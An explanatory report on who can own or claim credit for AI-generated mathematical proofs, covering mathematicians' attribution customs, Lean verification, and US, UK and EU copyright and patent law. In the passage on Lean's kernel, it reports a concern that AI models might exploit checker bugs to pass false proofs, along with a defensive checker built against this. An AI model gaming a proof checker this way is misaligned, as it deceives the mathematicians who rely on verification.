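# Intellectual property and credit for AI-generated mathematical proofs

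## What the Financial Times reported, and how mathematicians normally give credit

In 2026 AI models solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Such results raise the questions of whether anyone can hold legal rights in the proof and whom mathematicians should credit for it. Both answers depend on how much the model did. A proof is AI-generated if a model produced its central argument, even if people set the task, guided the work or wrote it up. It is AI-assisted if people supplied the central argument and a model helped with parts of the proof.

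In late November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that mathematicians admire these results and are uneasy about them. Мамров (2026), in *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ*, summarized the article for the Russian news site Vesti and listed fears about the demand for mathematicians, respect for intellectual property, and the usefulness of results that nobody fully understands. RT на русском's *FT* (2026) has the same list. Neither summary includes a case of infringement or specifies a kind of property, so the fear about intellectual property, as reported, could be about law, credit among colleagues, or both.

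The mathematicians quoted in the summaries talked mostly about understanding. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the paper that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had removed several technical obstacles from his own work. But nobody had yet checked the proof, and Kim still did not know whether anyone understood it, which he thought left everybody in a very strange position. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* (2026), which reports the remark at more length, adds that Kim thought it good, from a purely mathematical point of view, to have the problem solved, but had doubts about how the solution was reached.

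Ana Caraiani, a professor of mathematics at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof in large part a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures people built. She worried that AI companies' growing influence on scientific institutions could widen inequality among researchers. She also said that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true. Her remark about human structures bears on the question of property, because if the proof is largely a human achievement, many mathematicians who had no part in producing it have some claim on it. Mathematicians ordinarily claim credit rather than money.

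Vesti and RT both called the Riemann proof "alleged", and Life.ru wrote that it had yet to win wide recognition. These descriptions were out of date. A week earlier, the volunteers who maintain the proof language Lean and its library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Theorems, proofs and formal proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A conjecture is one that mathematicians suspect to be true but have not proved. A proof is an argument that reaches the statement step by step from things already established.

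One example is the statement that every whole number *n* above 1 has a prime factor. If *n* is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise, some smaller number *k*, also above 1, divides it, and the same reasoning applies to *k*. The numbers cannot keep shrinking forever, so the process eventually reaches a prime *p*. Since *p* divides *k* and *k* divides *n*, *p* divides *n*.

Most mathematicians would accept that paragraph, although it skips steps. For instance, it assumes without proof that if one number divides a second, and the second divides a third, then the first divides the third. Research papers skip far more. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions and dependent on what the community already knows, and that they fairly often contain small mistakes.

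A formal proof gives the theorem's statement and the whole argument, with no steps skipped, in a language that a computer can check. The language most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's website uses the prime-factor theorem as a sample. The code defines a prime, states the theorem, splits the argument into the same two cases, applies the theorem to the smaller number *k*, and ends with the chain of divisibility. An automatic command fills in the routine steps.

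Few people write such proofs from scratch. Rothgang explains in *Introduction to Mathlib* that a user imports definitions and theorems from the Mathlib library, writes the new statement, writes its proof using commands called tactics, and lets Lean check it. Once the new theorem is in Mathlib, other people can use it in their own proofs. Volunteers built most of the library. Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems (many of them generated automatically), 770 contributors, and 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. Taylor gives Mathlib's size as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals.

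A small program called the kernel must accept every proof before Lean counts it as valid. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any model do this without being asked, but took the worry seriously enough to write a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

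The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody was going to check it by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four other things:

1. The statement had to be the right one, since a proof of some subtly different sentence would be worthless. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted.
2. The code had to compile without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
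3. The theorem at the end of the code had to be Mathlib's theorem. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The raw proof had to satisfy the kernel and a range of independent checkers, con-leche among them.

A lot of work labelled "checked in Lean" has not passed all of these tests. In mid-November, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, warned that AI-generated code needs to pass them before readers can rely on it. The post added that nobody had yet run them systematically on the papers in OpenAI's October release.

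Even a perfect check does not resolve Kim's difficulty. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026) compares an ordinary proof to walking directions, such as "go down this street, then turn left at that one." A Lean proof is more like an instruction to lift the left foot, move it six inches, then lift the right foot and avoid the pebble. Anyone who follows it will arrive without having learned the way. A formal proof also does not settle whose theorem it is, because the kernel would accept the same file from anybody and does not record where the idea came from.

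### How people set a model to work

A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text of the request, and the model returns an output. The prompt can be simple. Goldberg gives an example of the kind that models began to use to solve some research problems in the late summer of 2026. In it, the user names the problem, suggests one or two earlier works to build on, tells the model to keep trying and to check its results, and asks for a Lean certificate and the source of a finished paper. Models fail to solve many problems this way, but they solved some that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve.

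A mathematician who works this way uses a public model and pays by subscription or per use. They choose the problem and supply any ideas that go into the prompt. A colleague with the same subscription can try the same thing. Taylor has published instructions that any subscriber can use to verify their own papers in Lean.

In an in-house run, by contrast, the company's staff choose the problem and may use a model that no outsider can use, and outsiders learn only what the company publishes about the run. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an advisory group that had gathered over 600 replies from mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The difference is considerable for credit, because if a proof came from a public model, other people can at least repeat the prompt and see how far the model gets without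 hints. After an in-house run, they have to rely on the company's account of how much came from the model and how much from people, or from ideas that reached the company in some other way.

Money is less of a barrier to producing AI-generated proofs than one might expect. *Mathematicians need to act*, a polemic by tasmin, a mathematician who studies percolation, cites ten results from OpenAI, including the solution of a well-known problem in group theory. The whole batch cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers for a public model.

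### How credit ordinarily works

In mathematics, a person or group gets credit when other mathematicians recognize them as the source of a result or idea. Credit has no legal force. The American Mathematical Society (2005) wrote down the main customs in its ethical guidelines, last revised in 2022, and acknowledges in the preamble that it cannot enforce them.

Priority, or credit for being first, usually goes to whoever has the earliest dated public text. Today that text is normally a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Mathematicians nearly always post preprints on the arXiv server, which dates every version. Journals are too slow to establish priority. A statement in the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* cites a 1992 survey in which papers took an average of 600 days to appear, and notes that journals increasingly accept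 citations of arXiv preprints that no referee has approved.

The American Mathematical Society asks its members to give credit even for results that have only been announced, because knowing that something is true is valuable, however one learns it. In return, anyone who announces a result should publish the details without unreasonable delay, because a premature claim holds back everyone else working toward the same goal.

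In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes preparing a last invited talk after leaving academia for a startup. While doing so, Bessis saw how to prove a strong new theorem and added it to the final slide as an informal remark, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up properly. Bessis now thinks this was foolish, because claiming the result destroyed anyone else's incentive to do the work. A company that announces a theorem and withholds the proof puts its competitors, and their students, in much the same position.

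Mathematicians give credit for ideas as well as for finished theorems. The American Mathematical Society considers it plagiarism to knowingly present another person's discovery as one's own, whether the discovery was written or spoken, published or not. Authors cannot claim independence on the grounds that they were unaware of widely known results. When two groups do reach identical results independently, the society suggests that they consider a joint paper. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, a paper from an advisory group, recommends that AI companies follow the same custom and cite the papers in which a proof's ideas first appeared, even if their models found those ideas independently.

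A mathematician who reads a model's output may be unable to tell that the key step comes from somebody's lecture notes. Because the society's definition of plagiarism includes the word "knowingly", that mathematician is not a plagiarist, but the lecturer still loses the credit. The customs for giving credit assume that an author can remember, at least roughly, where an idea came from.

People disagree about how well mathematicians follow these customs. tasmin describes a community that takes honest attribution seriously, where it would be in poor taste to write up an idea that a colleague, especially a junior one, had mentioned in conversation. But András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that scooping, or beating somebody to publication with their own idea, is more common than the community would like to admit. Juhász thinks twice before discussing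 unfinished work with anyone. Some scooping is deliberate, and some happens when a listener forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" what was said in it. Juhász also distinguishes whether one may race somebody to a theorem from how one treats ideas heard in confidence.

tasmin may be too kind to the profession and Juhász too hard on it, but both accounts suggest that capable models are bad for open conversation. tasmin has a proof strategy that a human rival would need three to six months to turn into a paper of about 70 pages. tasmin guesses that a leading model could do it for around $200. The labor used to deter theft as much as the risk of disgrace did. If a model does the labor, only the risk of disgrace remains, and it does little to deter a rival who sincerely does not know where the idea came from.

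Mathematicians call a result "folklore" when specialists know it and no particular person claims it. According to tasmin, a mathematician will sometimes write down an entirely original proof and still label it folklore, or post it as just an expository note, because they feel that the techniques were not really new and that the argument belongs to the community. tasmin describes mathematical work in general as "carefully-attributed collective property", where "property" is a moral idea rather than a legal one.

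Mathematicians usually list the authors on a joint paper alphabetically. In its statement on joint research, *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), the American Mathematical Society explains that ideas grow out of long discussion among all the partners, so it is often meaningless to ask who contributed which. Almost 60% of joint papers from 2009 to 2013 listed their authors alphabetically. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since two surnames will fall into alphabetical order half the time by chance. The society also says that customs blend with those of laboratory science in the areas closest to it. It concludes, independently of the 60% figure, that mathematicians have no general notion of a "first author".

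Authorship in mathematics is close to all or nothing. The American Mathematical Society requires that every listed author has made a significant contribution, and that everyone who has made one is offered authorship. There is no lesser category for a contributor who did something useful but limited, and none for a contributor that is not a person. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, includes among the discipline's basic values that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness.

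Mathematicians' careers depend on credit. The American Mathematical Society calls the publication record the basic "statistic" behind decisions on promotion, salary and funding, although it wants experts to judge the substance of the work rather than count citations. In practice, judging substance has tended to mean looking at which hard problems a mathematician has solved. Goldberg writes that the profession judges doctoral students and young mathematicians by their record on open problems. In the summer of 2026, AI models settled three famous open problems within a short time. Howlett, in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, observes that a few months earlier, settling any one of them would have been enough to win a young mathematician a coveted tenure-track job.

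The fears about property and unemployment in the *Financial Times* report are partly the same. Mathematicians receive credit for theorems rather than selling them, and universities and funders give jobs and grants on the basis of that credit. If a company's model proves a result that a postdoc was two months from finishing, the postdoc can be worse off even if no court finds that anything was stolen. Caraiani's worry about inequality is related. Alper and colleagues expect that hiring, funding and recognition may come to favor the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who lack access to the tools or do not want to use them.

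Ownership, unlike credit, is a legal right to stop other people from doing something, such as copying a text or using an invention, and it can belong to somebody who had no part in the discovery. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians credit him with proving it. But anyone may state the theorem, teach it or build on it without asking him or paying a fee, because nobody owns it. The wording of the article in which the proof appeared can have an owner, who may be a publisher that contributed nothing to the mathematics.

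## Copyright in theorems, written proofs and proof code

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had worked out with the company's model, Claude. Within two days, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, asked who owned it. The questions were whether a proof generated by an employee belongs to the employer as "work for hire", whether nobody owns a proof generated by an AI, and whether an author's moral rights, such as the right to be named, apply at all. Most of these questions have answers in copyright law, but the answers differ for the theorem, the argument and the text, and to some extent between countries.

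### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it. A theorem fits several of these terms. It is excluded whether mathematicians discover theorems or invent them, because the list includes concepts as well as discoveries. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property that binds members of the World Trade Organization, applies the same rule internationally, extending copyright to expressions but not to "mathematical concepts as such".

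The words "as such" allow copyright in mathematical writing, such as the text of Wiles's article. The US Supreme Court distinguished a text from the method it explains in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included blank forms for using it. The court held that copyright in the book gave no monopoly over the system. It remarked in passing that copyright in a work on mathematical science does not let its author stop an engineer from using the methods in it.

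A proof's line of argument is more specific than the theorem but more abstract than the wording. Its steps are the method by which the proof establishes the theorem, and section 102(b) excludes methods and processes from copyright in any form. A rival could therefore probably follow a published proof lemma by lemma, in different words, without infringing copyright, whereas a court may find that retelling a novel's detailed plot in new words copies expression. Mathematicians would still consider it plagiarism to follow the proof that closely without citing it.

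### When an idea has only a few possible wordings

When there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright in the words could amount to copyright in the idea, so US courts refuse to protect the words. Courts call this merger. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a federal appeals court let a company copy another promoter's sweepstakes rule almost word for word, because there were only a few ways to state such a simple rule.

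The case closest to mathematics is *Ho v. Taflove* (2011), in which two engineers sued colleagues who had published papers using a mathematical model of electron behavior that one of the plaintiffs had devised. The appeals court treated the model as an idea, which copyright does not protect. The plaintiffs also lost on the model's equations, figures and accompanying text because they could not show that there were other ways to write them. Their grievance looks like one about credit, for which copyright law gave them no remedy.

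A short proof is in much the same position as those equations. The earlier proof about prime factors, which passes to smaller and smaller divisors, can't be worded very differently. Another writer could start from the smallest divisor above 1 and observe that it must be prime, but that would be a slightly different argument rather than new wording for the old one.

The Riemann release shows how much the length of a long proof can vary. The website *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which maps the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewrite that proves the same five theorems. It comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Since the same development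 can take 76,000 lines or 17 million, there are more than a few ways to write it, and merger does not rule out copyright in the whole.

Copyright is still limited for parts of the code that leave little room for choice. The longest chain of files in which each imports the one before has a length of 203, and logic fixes the order along that chain. Many lines of Lean only apply a known theorem to the next expression, which also leaves little to choose. When US courts compare computer programs, they tend to disregard elements dictated by efficiency, an approach that goes back to *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The compact edition therefore has a weaker case for copyright than the readable one, because removing every spare line leaves fewer free choices to protect.

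### Whether a person wrote it

The 17-million-line version has no shortage of choices, but Claude made most of them, and US law requires a human author.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that his system, the Creativity Machine, had produced on its own, and he listed the machine as the author (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sided with the Office. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, though it never defines "author", so works that an AI system creates entirely by itself are ineligible. The judges relied on other parts of the Act that are hard to apply to a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's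 life plus 70 years, can pass to a surviving spouse or children, and needs a signature to transfer.

Thaler also relied on the work-for-hire rule, which treats an employer as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs, and compared the machine to an employee. The court replied that a human must first have authored the work. So the American answer to theHigherGeometer's first question is that a company can take over its employees' copyrights under this rule, but the rule does not create a copyright in text that only a machine wrote.

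On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which ended the case. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits, and the justices could still take up the question in another case.

Because Thaler's application disclaimed any human contribution, the courts never had to decide how much human contribution copyright requires. The Copyright Office addressed this question in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them. One sign of this is that the same prompt can produce different outputs. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't make the user an author, however much effort it takes, because US copyright does not reward effort for its own sake.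 The Office allowed that future tools might give users enough control to change this conclusion. Its report guides its own examiners, and a court could disagree with it.

People can still hold copyright in what they contribute to AI-generated material. A user whose own text goes into the prompt and remains recognizable in the result keeps the copyright in that text. Someone who creatively selects and arranges AI-generated material can own the arrangement, and someone who edits it creatively can own the changes. The Office had already taken this approach in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, accepting copyright in the words and layout but not in the AI-generated pictures. That year it also refused to register a prize-winning image by Jason Allen, who reported using at least 624 prompts to make it. Allen challenged the refusal in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

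Under these rules, copyright in a paper and credit for its mathematics can go to different people. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In the Office's view, nobody owns US copyright in the text of those papers. In one exception, a person edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. That editor may own copyright in the rewritten sentences without contributing to the mathematics. A mathematician who supplies every idea in a proof and lets an AI model write the paper deserves credit for the theorem but has no copyright in the paper.

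### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law provides for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Copyright then lasts 50 years. Software counts as a literary work, so the section can apply to Lean code. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* treats whoever enters the prompts as the "author" of generative AI output in most cases. An AI company could dispute that by citing *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), in which the High Court treated a video game's programmer, not the player, as having arranged for the images on the screen.

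The UK may repeal section 9(3), which protects computer-generated works. The government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, covers these works as well as the better-known dispute over training data. RPC notes that 78% of online respondents to the government's consultation opposed keeping the protection, and that the government would prefer to repeal it. Under that plan, AI-assisted works would keep their copyright where a person had contributed creatively, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). But Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* points out that ministers had not made a final decision, so the report left section 9(3) in force. Ministers had found little evidence that anyone relies on it.

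Lawyers also doubt how much effect section 9(3) can have in its present form. A literary work must be original to have copyright in Britain, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023) that originality means the author's own intellectual creation. A text with no human author seems unable to meet that test. Either a looser standard applies to works under section 9(3), or the section names an author for works that have no copyright.

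That test of originality came from the European Union, whose Court of Justice looks for free and creative choices that give a work the author's personal touch. The same test also covers cases that the merger doctrine would handle. In a 2010 ruling on software interfaces, the court held that an author cannot be original where technical function dictates the expression, or where there are very few ways to implement an idea. A machine's choices don't count as anyone's personal touch. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide for programmers from a European free-software charity, states that only a natural person can be an author and treats the UK and Ireland as outliers. Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* goes too far in calling the British provision unique, since Ireland has a similar one.

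### The Riemann release, layer by layer

The Riemann release combines unprotected mathematics, machine-written code and human prose, so it has no single owner. The table lists the likely copyright holder for each part.

| Layer | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement of the hypothesis | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| The line of argument | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
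| The machine-written Lean files | Nobody, except for any parts a person wrote | Possibly Alpöge or Anthropic, under section 9(3) | Nobody, except for any parts a person wrote |
| Alpöge's announcement | Alpöge or Anthropic | Alpöge or Anthropic | Alpöge or Anthropic, depending on national law |
| Rubinstein's later exposition | Rubinstein, for the human contribution | Rubinstein, possibly for all of it | Rubinstein, for the human contribution |

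*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Its substance is a single line of code. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A programmer could instead consider only zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Alpöge's release does for the related result on Dirichlet L-functions. There are few other ways to write the statement, so this is a clear case of merger. Loeffler and Stoll hold the copyright in their article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which describes the project that included this formal statement, but anyone is free to state the hypothesis.

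Copyright doesn't cover the line of argument either, including the parts that came from Alpöge, so Sernau's group could reuse the ideas without anyone's permission. They might have needed permission if they had kept large stretches of the original code and that code had been under copyright.

For the Lean files, Alpöge guided the approach, but guidance consists of ideas, which in the Copyright Office's view don't make someone the author of the output. Any file that a person typed by hand could be an exception. In Britain, Alpöge could claim copyright on the grounds of having made the arrangements necessary to create the files. Anthropic could reply that it built Claude, or that Alpöge did the work as its employee, since British employers own what their employees write in the course of their work. Anthropic probably has the better claim, if any copyright exists.

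Moral rights would not help Alpöge with these files. US federal law grants them only to visual artists. Britain's 1988 Act excludes computer programs and computer-generated works from the right to be identified as the author. EU countries have their own moral rights laws, which also presuppose a human author. If mathematicians keep Alpöge's name attached to the proof, they will do so by custom.

The announcement is ordinary copyrightable text, except for a timeline that Claude supplied. Under American and British law, Anthropic owns the copyright if writing the announcement was part of Alpöge's job. The subject is research done at Anthropic, which suggests that it was, but Alpöge wrote in the first person and published on a personal website, which suggests a private work. EU countries have different rules for employees' writings, and a contract could also change who owns the copyright.

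Copyright ownership is hardest to determine for Rubinstein's exposition, which Rubinstein describes as a working guide written with Claude and two other AI tools, Codex and Gemini. The first version, dated November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, dated a day later, had 265, which suggests that the models did a good deal of the drafting. Rubinstein would own the copyright in the sentences that a person wrote or creatively edited, and perhaps in the selection and arrangement of the material. In Britain, section 9(3) might also give Rubinstein the copyright in the rest. A mathematician who studied the proof and then wrote an account without AI would own the copyright in every original sentence of it in all three jurisdictions, without having to ask Anthropic for permission.

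### What a license can do

A copyright license is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If a file has no copyright, users need no permission, and copyright law does not enforce the license's conditions. Someone could copy the file, leave out the names the license requires and ignore its other conditions. A company can try to impose conditions anyway by making people accept a contract before they download the file. The contract binds those who accept it, but not someone who gets the file from them without accepting it.

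A journal that takes over the copyright in an AI-generated paper gets only the rights the submitting author held, which may cover just a few edits. The arXiv server requires every submitter to grant it a license to distribute the paper. If nobody owns the copyright in the text, the license grants nothing, but arXiv can distribute the text without it.

Even so, a license is useful when ownership is uncertain. It saves users from working out which lines a person wrote, or whether a British court would find an owner under section 9(3). Anthropic's release shows the inconvenience of not having one. The mapping website does not store the Lean files because, according to the site, the Riemann archive "declares no licence". It stores names and counts, and fetches the code from a copy that somebody else put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Whoever made that copy may have infringed copyright if the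 files have any, and if they have none, the website's precaution was unnecessary. A volunteer who wanted to move some of the lemmas into Mathlib would face the same doubt.

Mathlib is released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. The software catalog ecosyste.ms lists the same license for Lean. Anyone may use, change and sell the code. People who distribute copies must include the license, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. They may license their own additions under different terms.

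The license also does not count a program as derived from Apache-licensed code if it merely links to that code. The Lean and Mathlib communities state that Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, and importing Mathlib creates no obligations by itself. The conditions apply to anyone who copies Mathlib's code into a release. They should also apply to the proof file that Sutherland offers for download, a machine translation of the whole proof (7.7 gigabytes compressed), because it has to include the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses and the Apache terms treat a mechanical translation like any other copy. None of these terms requires anyone to cite Mathlib in a paper.

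OpenAI's arrangements deal with citation more than permission. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement of the October release, describes protocols for revising and citing the papers but does not mention a license. Each paper comes with a citation that other authors can copy. OpenAI published an earlier batch of ten results in August. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the repository for that batch names and acknowledges two existing Lean projects on sphere packing that it builds on, and records that OpenAI contacted the author. The projects' licenses may have required OpenAI to keep some notices if it copied their code, but no copyright license could have required the acknowledgment if it borrowed only the mathematics.

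## Patents and secrecy for mathematical results

Copyright in a proof leaves everyone free to use the mathematics, but a patent would not. A patent holder can stop others from using an invention, even if they discovered it independently, normally until 20 years after the application. In exchange, the holder has to publish how the invention works. A company that could patent its models' discoveries would have far more control over them than copyright in Lean files could give it.

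### What patent law excludes

The US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful process, but the Supreme Court excludes abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two inventors sought a patent on a method for converting binary-coded decimal, which encodes each decimal digit separately, into ordinary binary. For example, the method converts 53 from 0101 0011 to 110101. The court reasoned that because the conversion had no substantial use except on a computer, a patent would cover every use of it and "in practical effect would be a patent on the algorithm itself".

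Limiting a formula to one industry does not necessarily make it patentable. Dale Flook tried to patent a method for updating the temperature or pressure at which an alarm goes off in a chemical plant. Only the formula was new, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused the patent in *Parker v. Flook* (1978). The court observed that otherwise someone could have patented the Pythagorean theorem by adding a final step that applied it to surveying. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, the court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber in which a computer used a well-known equation to calculate when to open the mold. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, but Diehr claimed a whole process for turning raw rubber into a product, while Flook's method only produced a new alarm limit.

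Courts now use the test from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about a computerized way to settle financial trades. A judge asks whether the patent claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept". Running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count as an inventive concept, and neither does the brilliance of the idea itself. In *SAP v. InvestPic* (2018), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that some statistical techniques were ineligible, even assuming they were groundbreaking, because the whole advance lay in mathematics.

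Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods from patenting, but only "as such". In practice, a claim gets past this exclusion if it mentions a computer. The requirement of inventiveness is harder to meet, because the European Patent Office counts mathematical steps toward it only if they contribute to a technical effect. Being faster than the previous algorithm is not enough by itself. In *Vicom* (1986), the Office's board of appeal was prepared to allow a patent on a quicker way to filter digital images, because the method changed a stored picture, which the board regarded as a physical thing.

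### RSA and Karmarkar's algorithm

Some mathematics has ended up in patents anyway. One example is the RSA cipher, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The recipient of a message chooses two secret primes and publishes their product and an exponent. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33 and the exponent can be 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and takes the remainder again to get back 4. Anyone who knows the primes can work out the exponent 7, but nobody knew a practical way to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product.

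The RSA cipher rests on a theorem that Euler proved in the 18th century, but MIT's 1983 patent claimed a communications system with an encoding device, a channel and a decoding device. Mathematicians could teach RSA and prove theorems about it freely, but until September 2000 American companies needed a license to sell products that used it. MIT had no such rights in most other countries, because they didn't allow inventors to apply for a patent after publication. Martin Gardner had described the cipher in *Scientific American* four months before MIT applied, which was within the year that US law allowed.

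In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as aircraft among routes, when the costs and limits are all linear. Geometrically, the permitted plans form a many-sided solid. The older simplex method moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner, and on some problems it visits an enormous number of corners. Karmarkar's algorithm moves through the interior, and the number of steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

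AT&T received a patent on Karmarkar's linear programming algorithm in 1988 by claiming methods of allocating resources, and marketed a system based on the algorithm for $8.9 million. It also withheld details of its implementation, which made it hard for other researchers to test its speed claims. The patent did not give AT&T control of the field. Philip Gill and four colleagues had shown in 1986 that the algorithm was formally equivalent to a type of method known since the 1960s, and other researchers developed different interior-point methods that became standard.

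### Who invented what a model found

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case about machine authorship, also tried to patent a food container and a flashing beacon, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US patent appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which it read to mean a human being. The court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system's help. The UK Supreme Court also rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2023.

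The US Patent Office's position is that people can patent inventions they make with AI. Its guidance of November 2025, which replaced a version from February 2024, treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The applicant must meet the usual test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A goal or a research plan is not enough. The 2024 version had borrowed a test for joint inventors, which asked whether the person had contributed significantly. The Office dropped that test for people working alone with AI, reasoning that a tool cannot be a joint inventor. A user who only wrote a prompt may find conception harder to show than a significant contribution, even though the revision sounds friendlier to applicants.

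Under patent law, a mathematician who supplies the key idea for an algorithm may be its inventor, even if a model wrote every word of the paper. Supplying the idea would not by itself give the mathematician copyright in the paper, because copyright protects expression rather than ideas.

The Patent Office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names, so a company could list the employee who typed the prompt. If the company later sued a competitor, the competitor could demand the record of prompts and outputs, and the court would invalidate the patent if it found that no human had conceived the invention.

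### Could anyone patent the faster Fourier transform?

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, uses on the order of *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) points out that it runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 included an algorithm that uses on the order of *n* (log *n*)<sup>1−ε</sup> operations. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10<sup>−13</sup>.

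A related algorithm in the same release, which multiplies whole numbers, illustrates the steps a patent would have to claim. According to *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026), it arranges the digits in a many-dimensional grid whose sides have prime lengths. It then transforms along all the dimensions at once, instead of one at a time as an ordinary method would. The simultaneous steps combine into simpler operations called Walsh transforms, which the algorithm can do in large batches with slightly less work than usual.

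All of these steps are arithmetic, so a claim to the algorithm itself would fail for the same reason as in *Benson*. OpenAI could claim an MRI scanner that uses the faster transform to build its images. That claim might succeed in Europe, where it resembles the one allowed in *Vicom*. In the United States it looks more like the one rejected in *Flook*, though it might survive if OpenAI could show that it had improved how the scanner or its computer works. Courts have accepted that argument for some software.

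Inventorship is a bigger obstacle. If the Fourier transform paper came from a single prompt, like nearly all the others in the release, the person who wrote the prompt had only a goal and the model supplied the method, so no person conceived the invention. An engineer who later worked out how to build the algorithm into a chip could be the inventor of that chip design.

In Europe, any application filed after October 6 would fail because OpenAI's own paper had already made the invention public. The United States gives an inventor a year from publication to apply, in this case until October 6, 2027, but that doesn't help if there is no human inventor. OpenAI may have applied before the release, but outsiders would not know yet because patent offices generally keep applications confidential for 18 months. The paper also prevents everyone else from patenting the algorithm. To be patentable, the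 engineer's chip design would have to be more than an obvious step from it.

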